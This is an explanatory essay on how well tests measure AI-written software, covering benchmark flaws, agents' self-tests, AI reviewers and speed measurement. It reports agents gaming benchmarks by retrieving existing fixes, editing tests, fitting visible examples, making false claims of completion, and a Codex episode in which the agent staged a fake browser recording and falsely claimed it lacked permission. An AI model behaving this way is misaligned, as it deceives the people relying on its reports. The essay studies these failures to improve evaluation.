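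The models from that experiment are obsolete, but newer test suites can have the same fault, especially when an AI writes the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests for ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs. Some early versions of the tests only requested the program's help text and checked that it exited without an error, so any program that started and exited normally would pass. Others accepted either of two different outputs. Yang, Lieret and colleagues wrote a script to flag tests with any of about 20 such patterns, then had Claude revise them. This cut the share of tests that a dummy program passed from 18.5% to 3.7%.

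The stricter tests lowered the pass rates of four leading models by 20 to 30 percentage points but left their ranking unchanged. Weak tests may therefore do little harm when comparing models, but they matter much more to someone deciding whether to install a program.

But a dummy is easier to reject than a program with one wrong condition. Zero2Repo, in which agents build whole projects from a description, has a more demanding check. Yang, Shi and colleagues first confirm that a reference version, adapted from the original project, passes every test. They then run versions with planted defects or forbidden shortcuts, all of which must score zero. Like mutation testing, this covers only the kinds of defect that somebody planted. Zero2Repo's strict rule also gives a score of zero for a single failed test, so the check doesn't show that the other tests are any good.

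The tests' expected answers don't come from the program being tested. For example, a test of digital signatures calculates the correct signature separately and compares it with the program's. AI models and the researchers also reviewed each task for weak tests and gaps in the description. They repeated the review until they found no defects, which took at most four rounds.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

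METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The tests can also be unfair, rejecting changes that are correct. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 from an older collection that had some unfair tests. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) says that many unfair tests remained and announces that the company has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

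OpenAI had examined 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of one particular solution | 35.5% | In the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions |
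| Tests check features missing from the description | 18.8% | In the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three bugs, and the description covers only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

An agent could solve the pylint problem correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name from the one the tests call.

The 59.4% figure applies only to a set of problems that OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no honest solution could pass those 82, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best reported score had already reached 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

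Some models solved problems that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django added this setting in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark, and each could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. So an unfair test lowers scores and also favours models that have seen the answer over those that rely on programming skill alone.

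OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail. But it published examples that anyone can check, and the evidence about memory also casts doubt on its own models' successes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks scores, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later retracted that advice as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. One task tells the agent to put a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions will fail.

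The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so models must have passed some of the broken ones. Weak tests can explain part of this, because OpenAI's reviewers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Agents may also have found some of the answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor in which an AI auditor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro came from retrieving the existing fix. The agent might have written some of those fixes anyway, so 63% may overstate how many successes depended on retrieval. Scores dropped sharply when Cursor hid the projects' history and restricted internet access, which is stronger evidence of that dependence.

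### The dispute over ProgramBench

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, blames the tests for the models' complete failure in ProgramBench's first results. The agent that wrote the tests could read the original source code, which the agent being tested can't see. The tests can therefore cover behaviour that the tested agent has no reason to look for. In an extreme case, a program might behave normally until somebody types a secret word.

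The post reports that the tests for seqtk, a tool for processing genetic sequences, use two commands, "hrum" and `kfreq`, that are missing from the documentation the agent receives, and that the agent writing the tests knew this. Yang, Lieret and colleagues, however, report that their audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used a command or option missing from the program's documentation.

The post and the audit can't both be right about the same version of seqtk's task, unless they mean different things by "documentation". The commands seem to be real. docs.rs' *Module commands*, which documents what appears to be a Rust version of seqtk, lists `hrun` and `kfreq`, so "hrum" is probably a misprint. But that doesn't show whether the benchmark's documentation mentions them. Anyone with the task could settle this by searching its documents and seqtk's help text for the two names, then searching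 the tests that count towards the score. The post is probably right about seqtk, because it names specific commands and an audit of nearly 250,000 tests could easily miss a few. Even so, one bad task among 200 would not show that the rest are unfair.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues also argue that hidden behaviour makes a task difficult rather than impossible, because the agent can run the original with any input. This argument works for edge cases of documented commands. If the documentation says that a program sorts names, for example, a careful agent should try an empty list. The argument is weak when a command's name appears nowhere, because the agent would have to guess it. There are about 12.4 million possible names of up to five lower-case letters, and trying them all within the six-hour limit would take 570 attempts a second. A fast computer might manage that, but the test would then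 measure brute-force guessing. An agent that remembered seqtk's source code from training would already know the name.

Under ProgramBench's strict rule, a single unfair test makes a task impossible to pass, though it would barely change the share of tests passed. The post therefore suggests giving obscure features less weight. It also suggests checking whether software that relies on the original still works with the replacement, much as Carlini checked a compiler by building Linux.

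A commenter raised a different objection after finding many tests marked as ignored because the original program had failed them. One task had 79, about 10% of its total. This is expected, because ProgramBench discards any test that the original fails. A copy of the benchmark on Harbor, a site for sharing such tasks, also scores programs only on "active" tests, so the ignored ones probably don't affect anyone's score. They do show that the agent sometimes wrote down the wrong answer, which is a reason to check the remaining tests more carefully. Comparing those tests with the original program can't reveal whether they are trivial or unfair.

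nickcheng0921 (2026), in *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1*, makes a related complaint, that an AI without human oversight can easily combine a program's options into hundreds of worthless tests. The same post criticises the researchers for running each model only once on each task. This may help to explain why, as the LessWrong commenter noticed, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 2.9% on a task where the weaker Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.5%. A single mistake in a build script could produce a gap like that.

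GPT-5.5's complete rebuild of cmatrix, a week after the benchmark's release, disproved the strongest form of the claim. Agents appear to have rebuilt several more programs since. Each success shows that the tests for that program can be passed, but says nothing about seqtk's tests unless an agent has solved seqtk. The programs that agents solve first are also likely to be those with the fewest obscure features, and a model may have memorized the original program. The narrower claim that some tasks remain unsolved because of their tests is still quite plausible.

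A trial with human programmers would help settle how many. Yang, Lieret and colleagues did not run one. They guess that an average task would take a person or team days, weeks or even months.

### Looking up the answers, and whether AI judges notice

In one trial, ProgramBench gave four models internet access but told them not to look for the original source code. Nine AI judges, three from each of three model families, then read the record of each attempt and decided by majority vote whether the model had cheated. For the three stronger models, the judges flagged 20% to 36% of tasks as cheating and disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of tasks.

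The second range may make disagreement look worse than it is, because one dissenter among nine judges is presumably enough to count as disagreement. If each judge independently departed from the majority on only 6% to 9% of tasks, at least one would do so on 43% to 57% of them. Yang, Lieret and colleagues also measured agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The judges scored 0.57, which is only moderate.

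Much of the disagreement was about the rules. Some judges counted it as cheating when an agent read the code of other people's libraries that the original program used, while others considered this ordinary research. People might well disagree the same way. AI judges seem to do much better when the rules are clear. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set programming problems in which agents could easily cheat, for example by editing the tests. It compared an AI judge with human reviewers and found the judge highly effective in unambiguous cases.

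AI reviewers can also look for faults in the tests, but they miss some. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, agents examined 286 suspicious tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process found 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers found 249. The gap was largest for weak tests, which the engineers named as the main fault more than twice as often as the agent-assisted process did. Agents may notice a strange requirement in a test more easily than a missing test.

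ProgramBench blocks the internet altogether, which avoids most arguments about what agents may look up, but models can still remember code they saw in training. Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team later reported agents finding other shortcuts despite the block, so evaluators need to check how an agent achieved a recent high score. Snorkel AI's own tests suggest that this check is becoming more important. Claude Fable 5 showed signs of recognising that it was taking a benchmark in 49% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and agents that recognised this tended to start looking for existing solutions.

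### Repairing ProgramBench

In August 2026, the company Vetto released 50 new tasks built on the same idea. *ProgramBench Vetted* describes four kinds of problem that Vetto tried to remove: duplicate tests, information left in the agent's workspace by mistake, ways to earn points without doing the work, and unfair requirements.

Duplicate tests matter when scoring gives partial credit. Suppose six of a program's ten tests check its help text in slightly different ways. A program that only prints help scores 60%, but it would score 20% if those six tests were merged into one. If a program must pass every test, the duplicates make no difference, because this one fails either way.

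For each program, Vetto has agents using five different models make up to 15 separate attempts to write tests. It puts the tests through the same kind of filter as ProgramBench's, then merges those that check the same behaviour. Other agents try to exploit the task or its scoring. AI judges look for leaks and poor tests, and when they find a problem that seems fixable, an AI "doctor" makes a limited repair and sends the task back to the same judge. If the repairs keep failing, a person takes over. People also make the final decision on each task.

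This addresses the complaint about a single AI working without oversight. The judges could still miss the same problems as the agents that wrote the tests, particularly where both use similar models, so the human decisions matter. Vetto also has not turned the documentation into a full specification. Agents still have to discover much of a program's behaviour by running it, and somebody has to decide how much discovery is reasonable to expect.

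### Auditing a suite before trusting it

A buyer or a team can check most of this without reading the whole suite. The clinic with 100 tests for its booking system could do the following in a few days:

1. Run the tests several times on a program that people already trust, if there is one. Remove or repair any test that it fails, even occasionally, unless the trusted program is wrong.
2. Run them on programs that are certainly wrong. Start with one that does nothing, then plant realistic faults, such as a cancellation that doesn't free the slot. If a faulty version passes, the suite needs another test.
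3. Run them on a correct program that somebody wrote without seeing the tests. Any failure deserves a look, because the test may insist on one particular design. For a large system this is expensive, so a team might do it for one important component.
4. Pick tests at random and find the sentence in the specification that justifies each one. If 60 tests from a large suite all have a justification, we can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the suite lacks one. In a suite of 770 tests, that could still be 38 tests.
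5. Find out what the agent could see. Check whether the tests or a solution were public, whether the agent had internet access, and whether it could read the project's history. Then write a few new tests and compare the pass rates. A large drop suggests that the agent knew the old answers, or that the new tests are harder.
6. Read the tests that every agent fails, which is where OpenAI found so many unfair ones. Read some that every agent passes too, since weak tests and leaked answers are more likely to be there.

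AI can do much of the searching for flaws in tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that examines tasks one by one for missing instructions, hidden dependencies and poor grading. A person should confirm what such a system finds, and write down what counts as cheating before asking an AI to look for it.

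If the audit changes the tests, every program needs a new score, because scores from before and after the change aren't comparable. A program that scored 85% on the repaired tests may be better than one that scored 90% on the original tests.

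## Whether AI agents can test their own work

A careful audit of a test suite takes people days, and writing the suite takes longer. Agents could do both in hours. That would make software faster to judge as well as to write, provided the agents do both well. Otherwise, a project can have thousands of passing tests that provide very little evidence of whether it works.

### Luu's Zstd experiment

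In September 2026, Luu tested whether agents write more reliable software when someone tells them how to test it. The agents had to write a Rust program that decompresses files in the Zstandard (Zstd) format, working from the written standard. They had no internet access and never saw the tests used to evaluate their programs. All of them used GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, at medium or very high effort.

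The experiment used 26 prompt conditions. One added nothing to the basic request, and most of the others named a technique or tool, such as "Use property-based testing" or "Use Lean 4". Four additional conditions gave the agent a "skill", a file of guidance that it can open while it works. Each condition had 80 runs at each effort level, for a total of about 4,800 programs. A run succeeded only if its program passed every hidden test.

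| Condition | Place among 30 | What the agents mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| Luu's own short skill | 1 | Identified risky areas and tested some of them better |
| Property-based testing | 2 | Wrote weak tests, a few of which found bugs |
| "Make no mistakes" | 6 | Behaved as if they had no extra instruction |
| No extra instruction | 9 | Wrote ordinary unit tests |
| Fuzzing | 15 | Sent random bytes, nearly all of them invalid |
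| Test-driven development | 24 | Wrote twice as many tests, but worse ones |
| Lean 4 | 26 | Proved arithmetic facts away from the likely bugs |
| Differential testing | 28 | Wrote the same code twice and compared it |
| Verus | 30 | Proved simple facts, but not about the program itself |

No condition did far better than the rest, and Luu warns against reading much into the exact order. The instruction "Make no mistakes" was a joke, and it was probably luck that it ranked three places above giving no instruction.

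Whichever testing technique the prompt named, the agents usually wrote the tests they would have written anyway and then used the technique superficially. The fuzzing agents, for example, mostly sent input that the program rejected immediately, so the code past its first input checks hardly ran. In 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs, the agent generated realistically structured input, and five of those runs found real bugs.

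Fuzzing and property-based testing did slightly better on average than formal methods at the higher effort setting, but results at medium effort were mixed. Formal tools ranked anywhere from fourth to last. One Verus proof assumed its own conclusion, that three numbers were within a limit. In 160 runs with Kani, which checks Rust code directly, one agent used it to catch a significant bug.

Test-driven development means writing a failing test before each piece of code. Luu had predicted, with 55% confidence, that it would do worse than average, and it did. *TDD inside the agent loop*, a small trial from the consultancy Thoughtworks, also found no clear benefit. An AI judge usually ranked the test-driven programs slightly lower, and they used about three to eight times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. One of these programs added a headcount to a dollar total,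 and the agent had written a test that required this result.

### Four identical streams

Some agents tested the right feature with an input that couldn't reveal the fault. Zstd can split data into four compressed streams, with a small table showing where each begins. The program has to decompress all four and join the results in order.

Several agents wrote tests in which all four streams were the same, so the tests could not detect a program that joins the streams in the wrong order. If each stream contains AB, the output is ABABABAB for all 24 possible orders, though only one order is correct. With different streams, such as AB, CD, EF and GH, a program that swaps the middle two would return ABEFCDGH instead of ABCDEFGH and fail the test. Identical streams also have equal lengths, so the tests would not detect a program that used the first stream's length for all four.

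In another run, the agent recognised that it might read a sequence of bits in the wrong direction. It worked out the right answer separately, audited its code and wrote a test. The program had the order backwards, but the test could not detect this because its input was a palindrome, which is the same in both directions.

Luu's skill took about two minutes to write and was partly an attempt to prevent this. It told agents to list likely mistakes before writing the code and to choose inputs for which code with those mistakes would give a wrong answer. The skill ranked first, although the agents ignored some of it and Luu had expected it to do poorly. The experiment tested one model on one task, so it is weak evidence for any particular prompt. It also measured whether the finished programs were correct, so it doesn't show how well an agent's own tests can distinguish a correct program from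 a faulty one.

### What a passing self-test predicts

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this more directly. Ten agents built 73 software features in stages, each time extending their own earlier code without being told whether it had passed the hidden tests.

The result of the agent's last test run only weakly predicted whether its code would pass the hidden tests for the new behaviour. The last run passed in 73.8% of stages, and 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. When the last run failed, 45.2% of stages still passed the hidden tests.

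The condition of the earlier code was a much better guide:

| Previous stage | Passed hidden tests, all stages | Passed hidden tests, after a passing self-test |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

The lead researcher checked 60 cases in which the agent had tried to test every requirement and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. In 46, the specifications stated or implied the behaviour that the agent got wrong, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code, so unfair hidden tests don't seem to explain the different results. A more likely reason is that an agent changes its code and tests until they agree and then stops, which makes a pass partly just a sign that the agent has finished.

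Self-tests may be more useful for repairs to established projects, where an agent can also run tests that people wrote. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs by a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B. Repairs passed the hidden tests 72% of the time when the agent's first passing test run used the file or module that held those tests, and 60% of the time when it used only the agent's own script.

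Writing more tests does not clearly help agents solve more problems. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When prompted to write tests, GPT-5.2 did so for nearly every problem. It still solved 359 of 500, the same number as before, although 27 of those were problems it had not solved without the prompt.

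Discouraging new tests halved Kimi's input text. Kimi also solved 13 fewer problems, but that difference could be due to chance. The agents' test files contained more lines that print a value than lines that check one, so many of the files were tools for exploring the code. These results may not carry over to new software, because some of the benchmark's answers were in the models' training data, and a test is of little use to an agent that can already reproduce the fix.

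### AgentSWE

In *AgentSWE* (2026), Wang, Qian and colleagues measured what happens when agents have only a few examples to test against. They asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. For most tasks, the coding agent received a written requirement and two examples, and could submit drafts for scoring on those examples. The researchers then tested the final version on six unseen cases, which also covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out.

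Each of the five builders tried to build ten new agents. In 11 of the 50 runs, the agent's last score on the visible examples was at least 90 out of 100, but these agents averaged 9.9 on unseen cases. The best builder averaged 19.1 across all ten tasks. When the task was to improve a working agent, scores rose by 13.1 points on the visible examples and 1.8 on unseen ones.

The researchers identified three kinds of failure. The counts below cover the 33 runs in which a builder delivered an extension to an existing product, and one run can appear in several rows.

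| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the visible examples | 13 of 33 | An agent for another task, database analysis, looked for phrases from its two examples. It scored 96 on them and failed all six unseen cases |
| Code that looks complete but doesn't do the work | 28 of 33 | A documentation agent left four of its five kinds of output empty in every unseen case |
| False claims of completion by the finished product | 13 of 33 | The same documentation agent declared its run complete |

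Reading the code would not have exposed most of the failures. An AI judge graded the source code of every newly built agent without running it. When the weakest builder is excluded, agents that scored zero on the unseen cases received 44.2 for their code, compared with 45.8 for the others. Yet 58% of the recorded runs on unseen cases failed a basic check, nearly always because the agent stopped with an error or ran out of time.

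These scores are probably lower than agents would get on ordinary software, because an AI agent's output varies from run to run and some scoring rules are severe. An AI model also graded most of the results. Scores for repeated builds of the same task varied widely, with GPT-5.6 Sol getting 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on one task. But the written requirement covered everything in the unseen cases, so a builder that tested against it could have found many of the faults.

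The researchers told one AI builder to write at least six varied test cases of its own and run its agent on them. Its average score rose from 39.2 to 48.9 for translating papers and from 29.6 to 31.2 for making slides. With three runs per condition, both increases could be due to chance, though the slide results became more consistent.

*Building to the Test* (2026) describes a similar failure with ordinary software. When agents could run the tests for a library they had to build, they put the tested behaviour in a throwaway demo and left the library itself unused or missing.

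### False reports of success

People who delegate work to an agent usually read its closing report first. AgentSWE compared 61 of these reports with records of what the agents had done. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports in which agents claimed to have finished, but none of the 21 in which they admitted that something was unfinished or had failed. An agent's admission of failure therefore seems more reliable than its claim of success.

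The researchers did not count a report as false just because the software later failed an unseen case. In one report they did count as false, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the final version of a program without having run that version.

Agents can also fabricate evidence. In mid-2025, Luu asked Codex to find which change had introduced a bug in a user interface. It first named a change outside the dates Luu had given, then one or two others that were obviously wrong. Its next answer was plausible, and Codex said a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex falsely replied that it didn't have permission and offered a recording from an automated browser instead.

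The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu was still suspicious, tried both versions by hand and found that the recording was fake. Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure. That model is old, but the episode is a good reason to ask for what a person needs to repeat the test, such as a commit hash and the exact steps, and then to repeat it.

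A more common problem may be that agents explain away real evidence. In FeatureArc, 367 stages ended with a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. The agent had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 cases. Some of the explanations were probably right, since nearly half of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests.

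### Where agents find real faults

Agents can be much more useful when they test software that already exists. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 tested 100 Python packages. The agent searched each module's code and documentation for rules the software was meant to follow, then checked them on generated inputs. When a check failed, the agent had to decide whether the fault was in the software or in its own test before reporting a bug.

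It produced 984 bug reports. An AI model ranked them, and the researchers set aside the bottom fifth and reviewed 50 drawn at random from the rest. They judged 56% of the 50 to be real bugs and 32% worth reporting to the developers. Of the 21 reports with the highest possible score, 18 were real bugs. Three of the fixes the researchers submitted have become part of the packages. One was for NumPy, a widely used numerical library, which sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that can't produce them.

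The researchers estimate that finding each real bug cost about $10. The cost may be somewhat higher across all the reports, because their sample left out the ones that looked worst. Even so, $10 is cheap for finding a bug in a mature library, and newer models would probably do better.

The agent's main weakness was that it couldn't always tell what the developers intended. For example, it reported that a function for calculating Easter sometimes returned a date that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the dates came from the Julian calendar, though they agreed it was confusing.

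Other studies also find that agents can choose good test inputs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), an agent could use up to 50 inputs for each of 41 programming problems to expose faulty solutions that had passed the sample tests. It caught 95.2% of these solutions, compared with 80.9% for the best existing generator. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that better models write fewer tests but catch planted faults more precisely.

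Knowing the right answer for each input seems harder for agents. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared agents' tests with human ones in 240 projects. The agents did better on the usual measures, mostly by writing more tests, but tended to take their expected answers from the code under test. In *REAgent* (2026), 23% to 46% of an improved system's tests were correct, compared with 13% for a simple prompt. Using these tests still helped the system repair more software.

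These findings fit the poor results from self-tests. A developer can rerun a failing test to confirm a bug, but has to work out which bugs passing tests would miss. An agent can therefore be good at finding bugs and still provide weak evidence that none remain.

### Whether a second agent is independent

Having a different agent write the tests or review the code can catch mistakes the first agent missed. For example, one of Bun's reviewing agents found that a program would release the same memory twice. This helps less when the two agents tend to make the same mistakes.

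Suppose one AI agent builds software and another tests it, and each misreads a requirement 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both misread it 1% of the time. If the tester repeats 60% of the builder's mistakes, both misread it 6% of the time. The tester then removes 40% of the risk from the builder's misreadings instead of 90%, even though it misreads requirements no more often.

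Testing in a fresh session removes one source of shared mistakes, because the tester can't see the builder's reasoning. But both still use the same model, with the same training and tendencies. In Luu's Zstd experiment, agents using differential testing never wrote two complete versions to compare, and they tended to write the same bug twice where a comparison might have caught it. In another condition, Luu asked agents to audit their finished code, and in 42 runs a separate agent did the audit. Those runs scored worse than the others, possibly because agents asked for help when their work was already going badly.

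Using a model from another company to review the code may not be enough to catch its errors, even though that model should have different tendencies. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models from four companies each review 2,180 finished pieces of code. Half were wrong, and each wrong piece was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers were right 53% of the time. The more lenient ones accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the stricter ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

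That was a hard test, since agents had already missed the mistakes when they submitted the code. The reviewers might do better with more obvious faults, or if they only had to check a particular bug report. Luu finds that several agents with different assigned personalities, including a contrarian, reject false alarms fairly well.

Changing the model doesn't help if the specification is wrong. If the clinic's instructions don't say whether two doctors may share a room, the builder and the tester may both assume that they can, and every test will pass. To catch this, the tester needs another source, such as a receptionist or the old booking system. Amazon's agents had one for the AWS emulator, because they could run their tests on real AWS.

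Even a little outside information can help agents correct their work. Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 real projects. The agents built each request on the code they had left after the previous one. Without feedback, they completed 51% of the chains on average. This rose to 59% when, after each request they got wrong, they were told only that verification had failed and were allowed one repair. Agents can evidently fix some mistakes that they don't find on their own. The person or program checking the work doesn't have to be perfect, either. In a smaller trial, wrongly rejecting one correct piece of work in ten lowered completion by at most two percentage points.

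### An experiment to settle it

Comparing agents' own test results with hidden ones, as in FeatureArc, can't fully settle how well the first predict the second. Agents usually stop when their tests pass, so there are few failing results to compare, and each agent has tested only its own program. A better experiment would run every set of tests on many programs:

1. Choose a few hundred tasks with hidden tests that people have audited. For each task, collect several programs that pass the hidden tests and several that fail. The faults should be ones that agents really made, since planted faults may be easier to catch.
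2. Have four testers write tests for each task: the agent that built one of the programs, the same model in a fresh session without the code, a model from another company, and a person.
3. Give some testers the builder's specification and others one that somebody wrote separately after talking to the same customer.
4. Fix the names and commands that all the programs must use, so that tests don't reject good programs for trivial reasons. Then run every set of tests on every program for that task.
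5. For each kind of tester, record how many correct programs its tests accept and how many faulty ones they accept.

The last two numbers determine how strongly a pass indicates that a program is correct. Suppose half of the programs are correct, and the tests accept 95% of those. If the tests also accept 80% of the faulty programs, a pass raises the chance that a program is correct from 50% to only 54%. If they accept 10% of the faulty programs, a pass raises it to 90%.

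Cuadron and Gupta have published their hidden tests and the records of every run, so researchers could start with those programs. If tests from a fresh session caught about as many faults as tests from another company's model, teams would have little reason to pay for a second model. If the separately written specification made the biggest difference, teams would do better to pay a second person to talk to the customer.

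## Whether the software is fast enough

A customer who explains what a program should do may also say how long they are willing to wait for a result. Most tests check only whether the program's answers are right, so a right answer passes whether it took a millisecond or a second.

In March 2026, an analyst timed an AI-written replacement for SQLite, the database. The replacement compiled and passed its own tests, but it took 1,815 milliseconds to do 100 primary-key lookups, about 20,000 times as long as SQLite, which took 0.09 milliseconds. A primary key is the value that identifies a row, such as a patient number, and looking up a row by its key is one of the most common database operations.

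The cause was a full table scan. SQLite keeps keys in order, so it can find a row by its key in steps that each rule out at least half of the remaining rows. The replacement could have searched an index the same way, but it read the whole table instead. Both methods return the same row, so a test that checks only the row would pass with either.

The gap grows with the table:

| Rows in the table | Rows a full scan reads | Steps in an index search | Ratio |
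|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 7 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 14 | 700 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 50,000 |

If every step took the same time in both programs, the table would need about 370,000 rows for the replacement to be 20,000 times slower. If the table was smaller, the replacement must have been wasting time in other ways too.

A single lookup took about 18 milliseconds, which nobody would notice while trying out the program. But an application that makes 1,000 lookups to prepare a report would keep its user waiting for about 18 seconds.

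The same fault can look mild or terrible depending on what the tester asks for. SQLRite, an unrelated database written in Rust, publishes timings for fetching a range of rows. It scans the table where SQLite uses an index:

| Rows requested | SQLRite | SQLite | Times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.99 ms | 0.06 ms | about 400 |
| 1,000 | 24.92 ms | 0.59 ms | about 43 |
| 10,000 | 30.15 ms | 6.24 ms | about 5 |

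SQLRite's time hardly changes with the size of the request, because it always has to read the whole table. Someone who tested only the largest request would find it five times slower than SQLite and might reasonably accept that.

### How to measure speed and memory

A tester can find most problems of this kind in an afternoon, if the steps come in the right order.

1. Set the limit before measuring anything. It should name the task, the amount of data and the computer. A clinic might require that a receptionist can find one patient among 100,000 within half a second, on the clinic's own machines. If the clinic waits for the results, it will be tempted to choose a limit that the program meets.
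2. Choose a realistic workload. A copy of real data is best, or invented data of the same size and variety. SQLite's developers have their own speed test, but as Chromium's *Official sqlite3 benchmark, compiled to WebAssembly* quotes them, every application is different and no test program can mirror them all.
3. Choose a performance baseline, the program or version to compare with. This could be the system the clinic already uses. Set it up as a competent user would.
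4. Check the answers before timing them. SQLRite does this once for each of its workloads, so a fast wrong answer never reaches the table of results.
5. Warm up. The first few runs are often slow because the computer is still loading files and filling its caches. Discard them, unless users will normally start the program from cold, in which case those are the runs to measure.
6. Repeat and interleave the runs. Run the new program, then the baseline, then the new program again. If all of one program's runs come first, a laptop that slows down as it heats up will make the second program look worse.
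7. Report the median time, the slow percentiles and the peak memory.
8. Double the amount of data several times and repeat.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA, takes these precautions further. It runs each program 10 times before timing it, then times 50 runs, and repeats the whole process three times. It also keeps the processor's speed constant and clears its cache before every timed run.

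The mean or median load time can look fine even when some loads are slow enough to annoy people. Suppose 98 out of 100 page loads take 50 milliseconds and the other two take five seconds. The median is 50 milliseconds and the mean is 149, but the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of the loads finish, is five seconds. A receptionist who opens 100 pages a day would have to wait that long about twice a day.

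It also helps to time the baseline against itself. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 32 unmodified scientific programs. The timing ratios should all have been exactly 1, but they ranged from 0.923 to 1.017. Noise of that size could explain a claimed 5% speedup, but not a 20,000-fold one.

The doubling in the last step has to continue for longer than one might expect. Suppose the clinic's system looks for double bookings by comparing every appointment with every other. It needs 100 milliseconds to start, and the comparisons add one millisecond for 100 appointments:

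| Appointments | Time | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 ms | |
| 200 | 104 ms | 1.03 times |
| 400 | 116 ms | 1.12 times |
| 800 | 164 ms | 1.41 times |
| 1,600 | 356 ms | 2.17 times |
| 3,200 | 1,124 ms | 3.16 times |
| 6,400 | 4,196 ms | 3.73 times |

The ratio is approaching 4, and 100,000 appointments would take 17 minutes, but a tester who stopped at 400 appointments would conclude that the program barely slows down. A ratio that settles near 2 means that the program reads through the data a fixed number of times, which is often acceptable. An index search gives a ratio close to 1.

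The tester should check memory use the same way, since a program that needs twice as much memory for twice as much data will eventually run out. To find a leak, the tester should instead keep the data the same size, run the program for hours, and check that memory use levels off. This check would have caught the memory fault in Bun 1.4.1.

### Bun's type checker and its two baselines

On 10 October 2026, Bun gained a type checker, which finds places where a TypeScript program uses the wrong kind of value, such as text where a number should be. Programmers normally use a tool called `tsc` for this. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, timed both tools on the source code of the editor VS Code, which has 10,947 files. Bun's checker took 1.75 seconds and 2.77 GiB of memory. The results for `tsc` depended on its settings:

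| `tsc` setting | Time | Memory | Bun's advantage in speed | Bun's advantage in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 checkers | 5.88 s | 9.23 GiB | 3.4 times | 3.3 times |
| Default | 12.58 s | 7.73 GiB | 7.2 times | 2.8 times |

Both comparisons are true. A developer who has never touched the settings can expect roughly the larger gain in speed. The smaller gain is better evidence about the programs themselves, because anyone could get more than half of the improvement by changing a setting in `tsc`. Using the default setting has the opposite effect on the memory comparison, making Bun look slightly less impressive.

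These figures are the mean of 20 runs on a 64-thread Linux machine. On a 16-core Mac, Bun's checker was between 3 and 6.4 times faster across eight projects. The number of files was a poor guide to the amount of work. One project with 2,883 files took Bun 1.20 seconds, and another with 2,881 took 0.28. A package of six files took 0.46 seconds, longer than a project with 839, presumably because those six rely on a lot of other code. Anyone who doubles the input to test scaling should therefore check that the work doubles too.

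The correctness evidence is strong. The checker passes all 51,210 of TypeScript's conformance tests. The team also deliberately broke the configuration of 72 open-source projects and compared the two tools' output, requiring every error to match in file, line, column and code.

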